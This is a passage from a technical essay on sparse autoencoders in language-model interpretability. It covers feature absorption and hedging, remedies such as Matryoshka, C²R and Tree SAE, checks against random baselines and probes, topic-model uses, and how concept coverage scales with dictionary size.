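Their measure of absorption automates this case study. For each letter, they find the group of latents into which it has split, and collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which the whole group is silent. They then estimate how much the model's answer depends on each of the other latents. A token counts as absorbed if the most influential latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. That effect is the change in the correct letter's score relative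 to the average score of the other 25. The rate is

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe classifies correctly

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens beginning with S, no feature in the group activates on 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 meet both conditions. The absorption rate is then 6 per cent, although the group misses 15 per cent of the tokens.

The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and showed no clear pattern across layers. Every autoencoder tested had some absorption, including smaller sets trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out tokens on which several latents share the absorbed direction or the letter latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later position in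 the prompt.

Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 on layer 12 of the same model. Standard BatchTopK autoencoders had an average absorption rate of 19 per cent, and a TopK autoencoder had 27 per cent. In larger models, the rate for BatchTopK was 15 per cent on Llama-3-8B but only 0.7 per cent on Qwen3-8B, so the rate in one model doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. Rare letters did not have higher rates than common ones, and Q, J and X were all below 10 per cent.

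### A latent that mixes in its neighbours

A dictionary can also be too narrow to give every feature a latent. Training to reduce reconstruction error then pushes each latent to partly cover the features that have none, a fault called feature hedging. Shi and colleagues list it with splitting and absorption among the documented failures of these methods.

The parent and child from the absorption example show how it works. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent, and ignore the sparsity penalty and the constant offset. If the latent points along p, it reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child, which costs a squared error of 1 on 2 per cent of tokens, or 0.02 on average. Now tilt the latent towards the child by an angle θ. The average error becomes

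0.08 sin²θ + 0.02 × (1 − sin 2θ)

The left-hand term is the new error on tokens with the parent alone, and the right-hand term is the error on tokens with both. The sum is smallest when tan 2θ = 0.5, which gives an angle of about 13 degrees and an average error of 0.0153. The best latent is therefore 0.97p + 0.23c. It still fires on every occurrence of the parent, but using it to strengthen "starts with S" would also add some of "short". If the child could occur alone, the latent would fire weakly on it too, and lose precision.

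The sparsity penalty causes absorption, while the reconstruction error causes hedging. With a second latent, the dictionary can reconstruct both features exactly, so hedging no longer reduces the error. But a second latent also makes the merged dictionary possible, and that dictionary has the lower loss. So in this example, a standard autoencoder of any width lacks a latent that points along the parent and fires whenever the parent is present. A single latent points in the wrong direction, and when there are two or more, the parent's latent fails to fire in some cases where the parent is present.

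Both faults can occur at once in a real layer. Common child features may have their own latents and absorb their parents, while features too rare to have a latent are mixed into others. This argument is based on the loss function and applies only to features that tend to occur together. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the autoencoder recovered independent features perfectly once it had enough latents. But the argument does apply to hierarchies, which human concepts often form.

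### Matryoshka dictionaries

If the loss causes the problem, one remedy is to change it, as Matryoshka autoencoders do by training several nested dictionaries at once. Martin-Linares and Ling describe a loss that adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first m₁ latents, only the first m₂, and so on, for a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < …. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without help from the later ones, which encourages them to stay general.

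Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent from our example, and the child latent is in the outer one. On a token with both features, a faithful parent latent leaves an inner error of 1, because the child is missing. A merged parent latent does not fire on that token, so both features are missing and the inner error is 2. Merging therefore raises the average inner error from 0.02 to 0.04, which works against the saving in sparsity.

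Because the inner dictionary is narrow, however, training still encourages hedging. Tilting the parent latent slightly towards the child lowers the inner reconstruction error, and the outer reconstruction only partly discourages this. Martin-Linares and Ling add that latents within a Matryoshka dictionary can remain redundant or combine independent features, and that training takes more compute because it involves several reconstructions.

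### Penalising similar latents that fire

C²R adds a penalty to the usual loss instead of nesting dictionaries. For each latent, Jin and colleagues find the other latent with the most similar decoder direction. The penalty for the pair is

(cosine similarity)² × (‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)

where ‖z₁‖ is the square root of the sum of one latent's squared activations over a batch of tokens, ‖z₂‖ is the same for the other, and a negative similarity counts as zero.

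In a batch of 100 tokens from the example, 8 have the parent alone and 2 have both features. The faithful latents are perpendicular, so their penalty is zero. In the merged dictionary, the cosine similarity between p and p + c is 0.71, and its square is 0.5. The parent latent fires 8 times at strength 1 and the merged latent fires twice at strength 1.414, so the penalty is 0.5 × (√8 + √4), or about 2.4. If this penalty is given enough weight, it exceeds the reduction in sparsity loss from merging.

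Jin and colleagues compared C²R with Matryoshka and with OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. All three build on BatchTopK. The averages below come from five training runs per method on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The output score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it disturbs them as much as removing the layer's activity would.

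| Autoencoder | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds with no loss in the output score, and Matryoshka cut it by about four fifths. Matryoshka's output score was only about a quarter of a percentage point below BatchTopK's, though Jin and colleagues count this against it. At layer 20, the two methods had the same output score and Matryoshka again had less absorption. C²R did better on Qwen3-8B and slightly worse on Llama-3-8B. Matryoshka also did better in two tests that edit a model's behaviour by removing or changing selected latents. On this evidence, C²R is a good alternative to Matryoshka, the older method, but has not replaced it.

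The splitting figures are weak evidence about either method. A value of 1.04 means 27 latents for 26 letters, and 1.10 means between 28 and 29. There are few natural ways to split a letter, so this task is a poor test of whether a method would split a concept such as "mathematics" across several latents.

Doubling the weight of C²R's penalty reduced absorption further but lowered the output score to 0.952. About 0.9 per cent of C²R's latents were dead, compared with 0.06 per cent for BatchTopK. Jin and colleagues warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are fairly similar.

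A lower absorption rate is imperfect evidence of less absorption, because the original measure only detects cases where a single absorbing latent dominates. If a method spread the missing direction over several latents, the rate would fall even though the parent latent still missed the same tokens. Reporting the recall of the parent latents as well would show whether they still miss those tokens.

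### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns latents to parents during training. A child latent can fire only if its parent fires, which rules out the fully merged dictionary. A parent could still meet this condition by firing at a tiny value, but the loss sums the reconstruction errors at every level of the tree, so a parent that contributes almost nothing raises the loss. The method periodically moves dead child latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

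They designed this after finding that co-firing is a weak test of whether two latents form a hierarchy. One latent responds to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but it also fires weakly whenever a second latent fires on "Republican" or "Democrat", so the usual test would treat the political latent as a child of the time latent. A third latent has no apparent meaning but fires on about 20 per cent of all tokens, so it appears to be the parent of many others.

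Cao and colleagues therefore also train a probe to predict when the child latent fires, and require both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to be among the five closest to the probe's direction. The political latent fails this test, while latents for particular kinds of time expression pass.

On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAE and Matryoshka had similar absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK. Tree SAE reconstructed more accurately than either, and many more of its parent and child pairs passed the stricter test. Its training loss was designed to encourage what that test measures, so some advantage was expected. In the same experiments, an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time to explain the remaining error, reconstructed most accurately but had more absorption than TopK.

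The tree's drawback is its rigidity. In one four-level autoencoder, 8 per cent of the latents at one level were dead until Cao and colleagues added the reassignment step, which brought the figure close to zero. They still list dead latents as a main limitation, and some pairs in the finished trees are unrelated in meaning.

### Whether the hierarchies are meaningful

Each of these methods came with its own tests. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) drew up common requirements in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and applied them to autoencoders trained on images. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for tennis and a child latent for tennis rackets. The racket latent should respond to a more uniform set of images than the tennis latent, and all the tennis latent's children should resemble one another. Whenever the racket latent fires, the tennis latent should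 fire too, usually at least as strongly.

They also correlate the parent's activation with that of its strongest child, among images where at least one child fires. A negative correlation indicates what they call soft absorption, in which a stronger child gradually suppresses the parent without switching it off. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, a parent latent similarly drops from 1 to 0.22 when the child appears. A test that checks only whether the parent fires would miss this suppression.

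Grandien and colleagues found that the latents generally provide a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that current methods have difficulty building good ones from them. Both hard and soft absorption systematically lowered the hierarchies' quality. They see a fundamental tension here, and the algebra suggests it arises because a proper hierarchy needs parent and child to fire together, which uses more active latents than firing the child alone. Their experiments covered only images, so they do not show how well the same methods would work on text.

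### The probe as a standard

The absorption rates from the first-letter task all depend on a probe. The probe determines which tokens the letter latent should have fired on, and its direction determines which other latents count as absorbing. The model may not use that direction as a unit.

In the parent and child example, the activation vectors are p on 8 per cent of tokens and p + c on 2 per cent. We described them as a parent feature that sometimes occurs with a child feature, but two features that never occur together and whose directions are 45 degrees apart would give the same vectors. If the network uses "short" as one unit that includes its spelling, the merged dictionary is correct, and the one we called faithful splits a single feature in two.

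The experiment on "short" is some evidence that the network has a shared unit for the letter. Latent 1085 affected the model's answer only through the probe's direction, which is also close to the direction of the general latent. Later layers therefore seem to read the first letter of "short" the same way they read the first letter of other words. But the experiment used prompts about first letters, and the model might represent the word differently when its spelling is irrelevant. Researchers have no comparable experiment for most concepts they care about, such as deception or bias.

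Whichever description is right, a detector that relies on latent 6510 to find words beginning with S will miss "short". To detect such words too, its designer would have to find every latent that covers an exception, or use the probe instead.

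## Tests against random baselines and supervised methods

Researchers have compared trained autoencoders with alternatives that take less compute, including autoencoders in which part of the dictionary stays at random values, and supervised methods such as probes, which need no dictionary.

### Recovering planted features

Nobody can check the latents of a real language model against a list of its true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activation vectors from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector as a sum:

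x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, which is usually close to 1. On average, 20 features are present at once. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. These settings exactly matched the true number of features and the average number present, which nobody knows for a real model. They then measured the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the closest decoder direction.

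When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its hard limit on the number of active latents per input, which leaves fewer other solutions for training to find.

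They also tried a more realistic version in which the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four autoencoders now explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

An autoencoder can explain much of the variance while finding few of the features, partly because some features are much more common than others. If frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences, and explained variance depends mostly on reconstructing those features well. Unequal frequencies can't be the full explanation, because three of the autoencoders also reconstructed the vectors fairly well when all features were equally common, using a different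 set of directions from the true features. A dictionary can therefore miss nearly all the features even when it has exactly as many latents as there are features.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues point out that their features occur independently, and argue that correlated features would only make the task harder. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. At an L0 of 100, the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others.

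In another respect, the artificial data are harder than a real layer. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so when one feature is read, 19 other active features of strength 1 add noise of about 0.44. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features, the same calculation gives noise of about 0.26. The 7 to 9 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of what autoencoders recover from language models.

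### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used real activation vectors to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with three deliberately weakened versions. Their main experiments used 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value. Training can still adjust the encoder, and so decide when each latent fires.
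- The frozen encoder keeps every encoder row at its random starting value. Training can adjust only the firing thresholds and what each latent adds to the reconstruction.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each decoder direction move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

The researchers added the soft-frozen version after observing an ordinary autoencoder during training. After 5 per cent of training, it explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, but most decoder directions were still close to their initial directions.

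The evaluation included three tests besides reconstruction. To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each latent and then used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages activated it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The sparse probing test used a classifier trained on a single latent, the one whose average activation differed most between examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment. Random guessing scores 0.5.

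Causal editing tests whether latents can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, researchers might replace selected latent values at the word "Paris" with the values from "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

The headline results look bad for trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these scores do not all belong to the same baseline. The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 show the difference:

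| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did badly on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would preserve everything else but fail to alter the target fact. The trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on editing, so the baselines had very little to match.

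The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder on editing, but its directions are not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In the first-letter experiments, the latent for "short" supplied the letter S to the model with a similarity of only 0.12.

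Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct if "within reach" means that the latent can point exactly along the feature, but a latent can carry a feature without pointing exactly along it. Even their strictest limit, 0.95, allows a latent to have a similarity of 0.31 to a feature. At that limit, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score to 0.64. I read the soft-frozen result as evidence that training need not move directions far, which is a weaker claim than that the directions do not matter.

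Fixing the firing patterns at random reduced interpretability more clearly. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, though some of those had quite abstract descriptions, such as words expressing kindness.

The statistical tests also show a clearer advantage for training than the headline figures suggest. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, trained autoencoders were significantly better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the differences that were not significant may be real but too small to detect.

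The criticism of the tests still holds, at least for probing. A single latent from a dictionary of random directions scored 0.69, so a trained autoencoder's 0.72 is very weak evidence that it has found the model's features. Some latents will correlate with almost any concept when there are tens of thousands to choose from. Klotz and colleagues already subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder from their results, and a partly trained one is a stricter comparison. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

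### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Another check is to randomise the language model rather than the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of their models had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

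One study fitted TopK autoencoders to trained and random networks and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated that latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents from the trained and random networks had similar scores. In a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

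The control suggests an explanation. Apart from the control, even the random networks gave the word "cat" the same embedding each time and processed it in the same way, so its activation vectors had something in common. An autoencoder can assign a latent to that pattern, and a description such as "the word cat" will predict it well. The algebra for a single random layer is simple. If the inputs are sparse combinations of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

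Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions change, not the sparse values z. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they do not determine which effect explains the language-model results.

Trained and random networks did differ in what the latents responded to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. It tended to stay lower in random networks.

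A high description score is therefore still useful, because it shows that someone can predict when the latent fires, but it does not show that the model learned the property. The problem was worse in large models. Random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones in the 70-million-parameter model, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, and claim only that average description scores can fail to show it.

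### Detecting concepts that already have labels

If latents correspond to concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect, especially when labelled examples are few or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, places in Manhattan and tweets expressing happiness.

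The study used the activation vector at the last token of each text, mostly from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For the autoencoder method, it picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents, and dictionary size made relatively little difference. The competing methods, which worked directly on the activation vector, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

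Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to one without it. To avoid selecting methods by their test results, they simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on each dataset's validation data and then applies it to the test data. They compared the practitioner's test AUC with and without the autoencoder method among the options.

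With plenty of balanced data, adding the autoencoder method to the practitioner's options slightly lowered the average test score. The practitioner chose it on 14 of the 113 datasets. An extra option can lower the average if it scores best in validation but does worse on the test than the method it replaced.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder latents in three harder conditions that were expected to favour them, but on average the latents gave no meaningful advantage in any of the three. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. Because flipping labels also corrupts the validation data, they compared one autoencoder method directly with logistic regression in that condition.

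On eight datasets, they also trained and tested on different kinds of text, and logistic regression usually performed better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". Latent 122774, whose description was "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, and it did not fire on the French phrase. Anyone who tested it only on English text would have concluded that it represented the concept of a living room.

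An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's maximum activation across the whole text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which latents won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then made a comparable improvement to the competing probe by letting it learn which tokens to attend to. When both methods could use either one token or many, the latents' share fell to 8.7 per cent, which means that more than half of their apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

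Two other 2025 studies, both cited by Korznikov and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on tasks that included detecting harmful intent in prompts, and said they would give autoencoder research a lower priority. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, found that even simple baselines were better than sparse autoencoders at steering a model towards a chosen concept. Makelov and colleagues had obtained better results when editing names in GPT-2 Small, but they used autoencoders trained on sentences from the task.

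These comparisons do not prove that latents fail to match the model's features. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a dictionary of the true features might have only a small advantage over a probe, because a probe can use any direction in the activation vector. They suggest repeating the comparison on models trained on board games, where researchers know more of the features. For detecting a concept that already has labelled examples, though, a probe is simpler than a sparse autoencoder and usually at least as accurate.

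### Concepts nobody has listed

A probe needs someone to name the concept first and collect examples of it. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for. On this view, most of the tests above use latents for a task that doesn't need them. An investigator who already has a thousand labelled examples of harmful requests should train a probe, but one who wants to know what distinguishes two collections of text, and has no hypothesis, has no concept to train a probe on.

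I think two findings by Kantamneni and colleagues support this defence, though the researchers did not count them as evidence for it. One of their datasets labelled sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The activations of a latent that appeared to fire on ungrammatical text conflicted with some of the labels, and many of those sentences did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgement differed from 25 per cent of the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this one latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

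Another dataset paired human writing with text from ChatGPT. One of the best latents, with an AUC of 0.82, fired mainly on full stops. This latent led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the data was flawed, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts more often ended with a space.

In both cases they later showed that logistic regression could have revealed the same fault. In the full-stop case, they ran the fitted classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation. That weakens the claim that only an autoencoder could have found the problem. But they concede that such a classifier gives a single direction that combines everything separating the classes, whereas latents can represent several differences separately. Public collections of latents with ready-made descriptions also make the search faster.

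The descriptions of latents need checking, because a latent can predict a concept that its description doesn't mention. A latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989. Another, whose description concerned strings of numbers, partly predicted which headlines came from the Obama presidency, with an AUC of 0.782.

Latents that are only roughly right can still help researchers discover concepts. If a latent fires on half the cases of an unfamiliar pattern, a researcher may notice the pattern, label examples and train a probe to find the rest. A missing latent is more serious, because researchers then have nothing to prompt them to look for the pattern. Huben's objection applies here too, since naming latents after training gives little information about which concepts are absent. In the experiment with planted features, the missing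 ones were mostly rare. If the same holds for language models, autoencoders will be least reliable for rare concepts, which people are most likely to have overlooked.

### Latents as topics

Topic models find the themes in a large collection of documents without being given the concepts in advance. They represent each document as a mixture of themes, such as 70 per cent football and 30 per cent finance, and each theme as a list of words with probabilities. The best-known example is latent Dirichlet allocation, from 2003. Girrbach and Akata argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2026) that a sparse autoencoder is already a topic model.

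Their model starts from an embedding D, a single vector that represents a whole document or image. They treat it as a sum of topic directions plus random noise:

D = Wa + noise

Each column of W is the direction of one topic, and a lists how much of each topic is present, with no negative amounts. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ², and large amounts of a topic are exponentially less likely than small ones, at a rate β. The most probable a for a given embedding is then the one that minimises

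‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β‖a‖₁

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the standard autoencoder loss, with sparsity constant λ = 2σ²β. Girrbach and Akata derive the exponential assumption from a model in which each document receives very many small contributions, each from one topic, and topics vary independently.

The derivation is sound, but it does not show that latents are themes rather than units in a network's computation, because the same algebra fits any sum of a few non-negative components. Independence is also a strong assumption, since parent and child concepts, such as punctuation and commas, occur together by definition.

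To turn latents into topics, they first train an autoencoder on the embeddings. Next they learn a word distribution for each latent by fitting the words in every document. The model gives a word the probability

0.3 × background frequency + 0.7 × Σ (latent's share of the activation × word's probability under that latent)

Suppose a document's activation comes 75 per cent from a football latent and 25 per cent from a finance latent, and the background has a weight of 0.3. If "goal" has a probability of 0.04 under football, 0.01 under finance and 0.001 in the background, its probability in the document is 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × (0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.01), or about 0.023. The background term stops common words from filling every topic. Latents with similar words are then grouped into as many topics as the user wants, without retraining the autoencoder.

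They compared the result with eight neural topic models on five text collections, including news stories, film reviews and tweets. A language model rated how closely each topic's 20 main words were related, from 0 to 100. It also tried to find an intruder among six words, five from the topic and one from elsewhere, where guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time. The results for the autoencoder and four of its rivals were:

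| Method | Intruder found, 50 topics (%) | Rating, 50 topics | Intruder found, 500 topics (%) | Rating, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder topics | 54.3 | 77.3 | 40.5 | 71.2 |
| TSCTM | 44.6 | 69.8 | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| CombinedTM | 40.9 | 70.2 | 31.8 | 50.8 |
| AVITM | 38.7 | 69.1 | 31.1 | 59.6 |
| FASTopic | 32.3 | 56.1 | 28.1 | 51.3 |

The autoencoder's topics were the most coherent throughout. As the number of topics rose from 50 to 500, its lead over the next-best method grew from 7 to nearly 12 points in the ratings but shrank from about 10 to 9 points in intruder detection. TSCTM's topics overlapped less with one another. On three image collections, the autoencoder again had the highest coherence, but at 50 topics it scored only slightly higher than CombinedTM in intruder detection (42.6 against 42.3 per cent), and several methods produced more varied topics.

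The grouping step may account for part of the advantage, because it puts together latents whose words have similar meanings and so should favour related words. Running an autoencoder with a frozen decoder through the same steps would show how much the learned directions contribute.

Girrbach and Akata also applied the method to 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints. Domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and then declined, while landscapes and buildings became more prominent in the twentieth century. Nobody had to list these themes beforehand, and a historian can check them by looking at the prints. Mistakes do less harm in this kind of study than in an alarm that must catch every case.

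### Filtering out accidental matches

A search through thousands of latents for one that tracks a concept will turn up some that match by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method for choosing among many variables. A knockoff is a fake copy of a latent, generated without using the labels, that correlates with the other latents in the same way as the original.

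A single classifier then receives all the real latents and all the fakes and learns to predict the label. The statistic for each latent compares the two weights:

W = |weight on the real latent| − |weight on its knockoff|

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of latents that lose badly therefore estimates how many of the clear winners were merely lucky. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10 per cent, the procedure finds the smallest threshold t for which

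(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tried this on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using an autoencoder with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. The method needs more examples than latents, so the test covered only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have scored at least 0.158 below their knockoffs, since (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093 and one more would exceed the limit.

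Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest is too strong. A latent may track dates well but be useless for predicting whether a reviewer liked the film. A latent that largely duplicates another may also fail the test, because it adds little once the classifier has the other.

The 10 per cent guarantee also depends on knowing how activation values are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates them with a bell curve, although they are often exactly zero and never negative. The classifier's 77.4 per cent accuracy was measured on the sentences used to fit it. The selection left more than 98 per cent of the dictionary untested, including most of the rarely active latents that would be needed to search for unfamiliar concepts.

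The knockoff filter removes associations that are coincidences in the sample, which is a different problem from the one random baselines address. A latent with a random decoder direction can have a real, repeatable association with sentiment, and should then pass the filter. Only an intervention on the model, such as removing the latent for "short" and checking whether the spelling answer changes, can show whether the model uses what the latent represents.

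## What larger dictionaries find

The features missing from a dictionary are probably the rare ones, and the obvious remedy is to add latents. Templeton and colleagues measured how coverage changed with the number of latents in their three dictionaries, which were trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each. A human rater then decided whether any description identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. A description like "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman" would barely qualify, and replacing "especially" with "such as" would disqualify it. This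 method answers part of Huben's objection, because the researchers named the concept before they looked for it.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the 34-million-latent dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of the 32 boroughs.

The figure is approximate. It could be too low, because the search would have missed a borough's latent if it was the sixth strongest. It could also be too high, because the rater accepted descriptions that covered only part of a concept and nobody measured recall, so a latent that counted as present might have failed to activate on many mentions of its borough.

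Larger dictionaries covered more concepts. Some of the extra latents split existing ones, as when one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became eleven in the largest. Others were new. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, where the smallest dictionary had nothing similar.

### How rare a concept can be

Most of the concepts with their own latents were common ones. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Elements that people often write about almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

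This follows from the loss, which averages error over all tokens. A latent lowers that average by the amount it reduces the error each time its concept occurs, multiplied by how often the concept occurs. Suppose a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens and a latent for it would reduce the error by 0.5 each time. The average error would fall by 0.00000005. Splitting the latent for a concept that occurs once in 1,000 tokens might reduce the error by only another 0.001 each time, but the average would fall by 0.000001, which is 20 times as much. Training may therefore split San Francisco into more latents before it gives a rarely mentioned borough its first.

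The researchers found a simple rule for the point at which a concept has an even chance of its own latent:

frequency at an even chance ≈ slightly less than 1 / number of alive latents

The number of alive latents is much smaller than the width in the larger dictionaries.

| Latents | Dead | Alive | One divided by the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
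| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many alive latents, so by the rule it reaches concepts about 11 times as rare. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. They suggest a link with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n times as frequent as the most common one. Under that law, a dictionary that learns concepts roughly in order of frequency would need ten times as many latents to reach concepts ten times as rare.

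The rule comes from one layer of one model and from concepts that are unusually easy to count. Each was a single word with few other meanings, though the count still included some false matches, such as the verb "lead" counted as the metal. Counting how often text involves deception or sarcasm is much harder. The autoencoders' training text was also very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a rare concept lacks a latent because it was too rare in the autoencoder's training text or in the language model's.

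### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. In the largest dictionary, 12 million of 33.6 million latents were alive, or about 36 per cent. At the same survival rate, a billion alive latents would require

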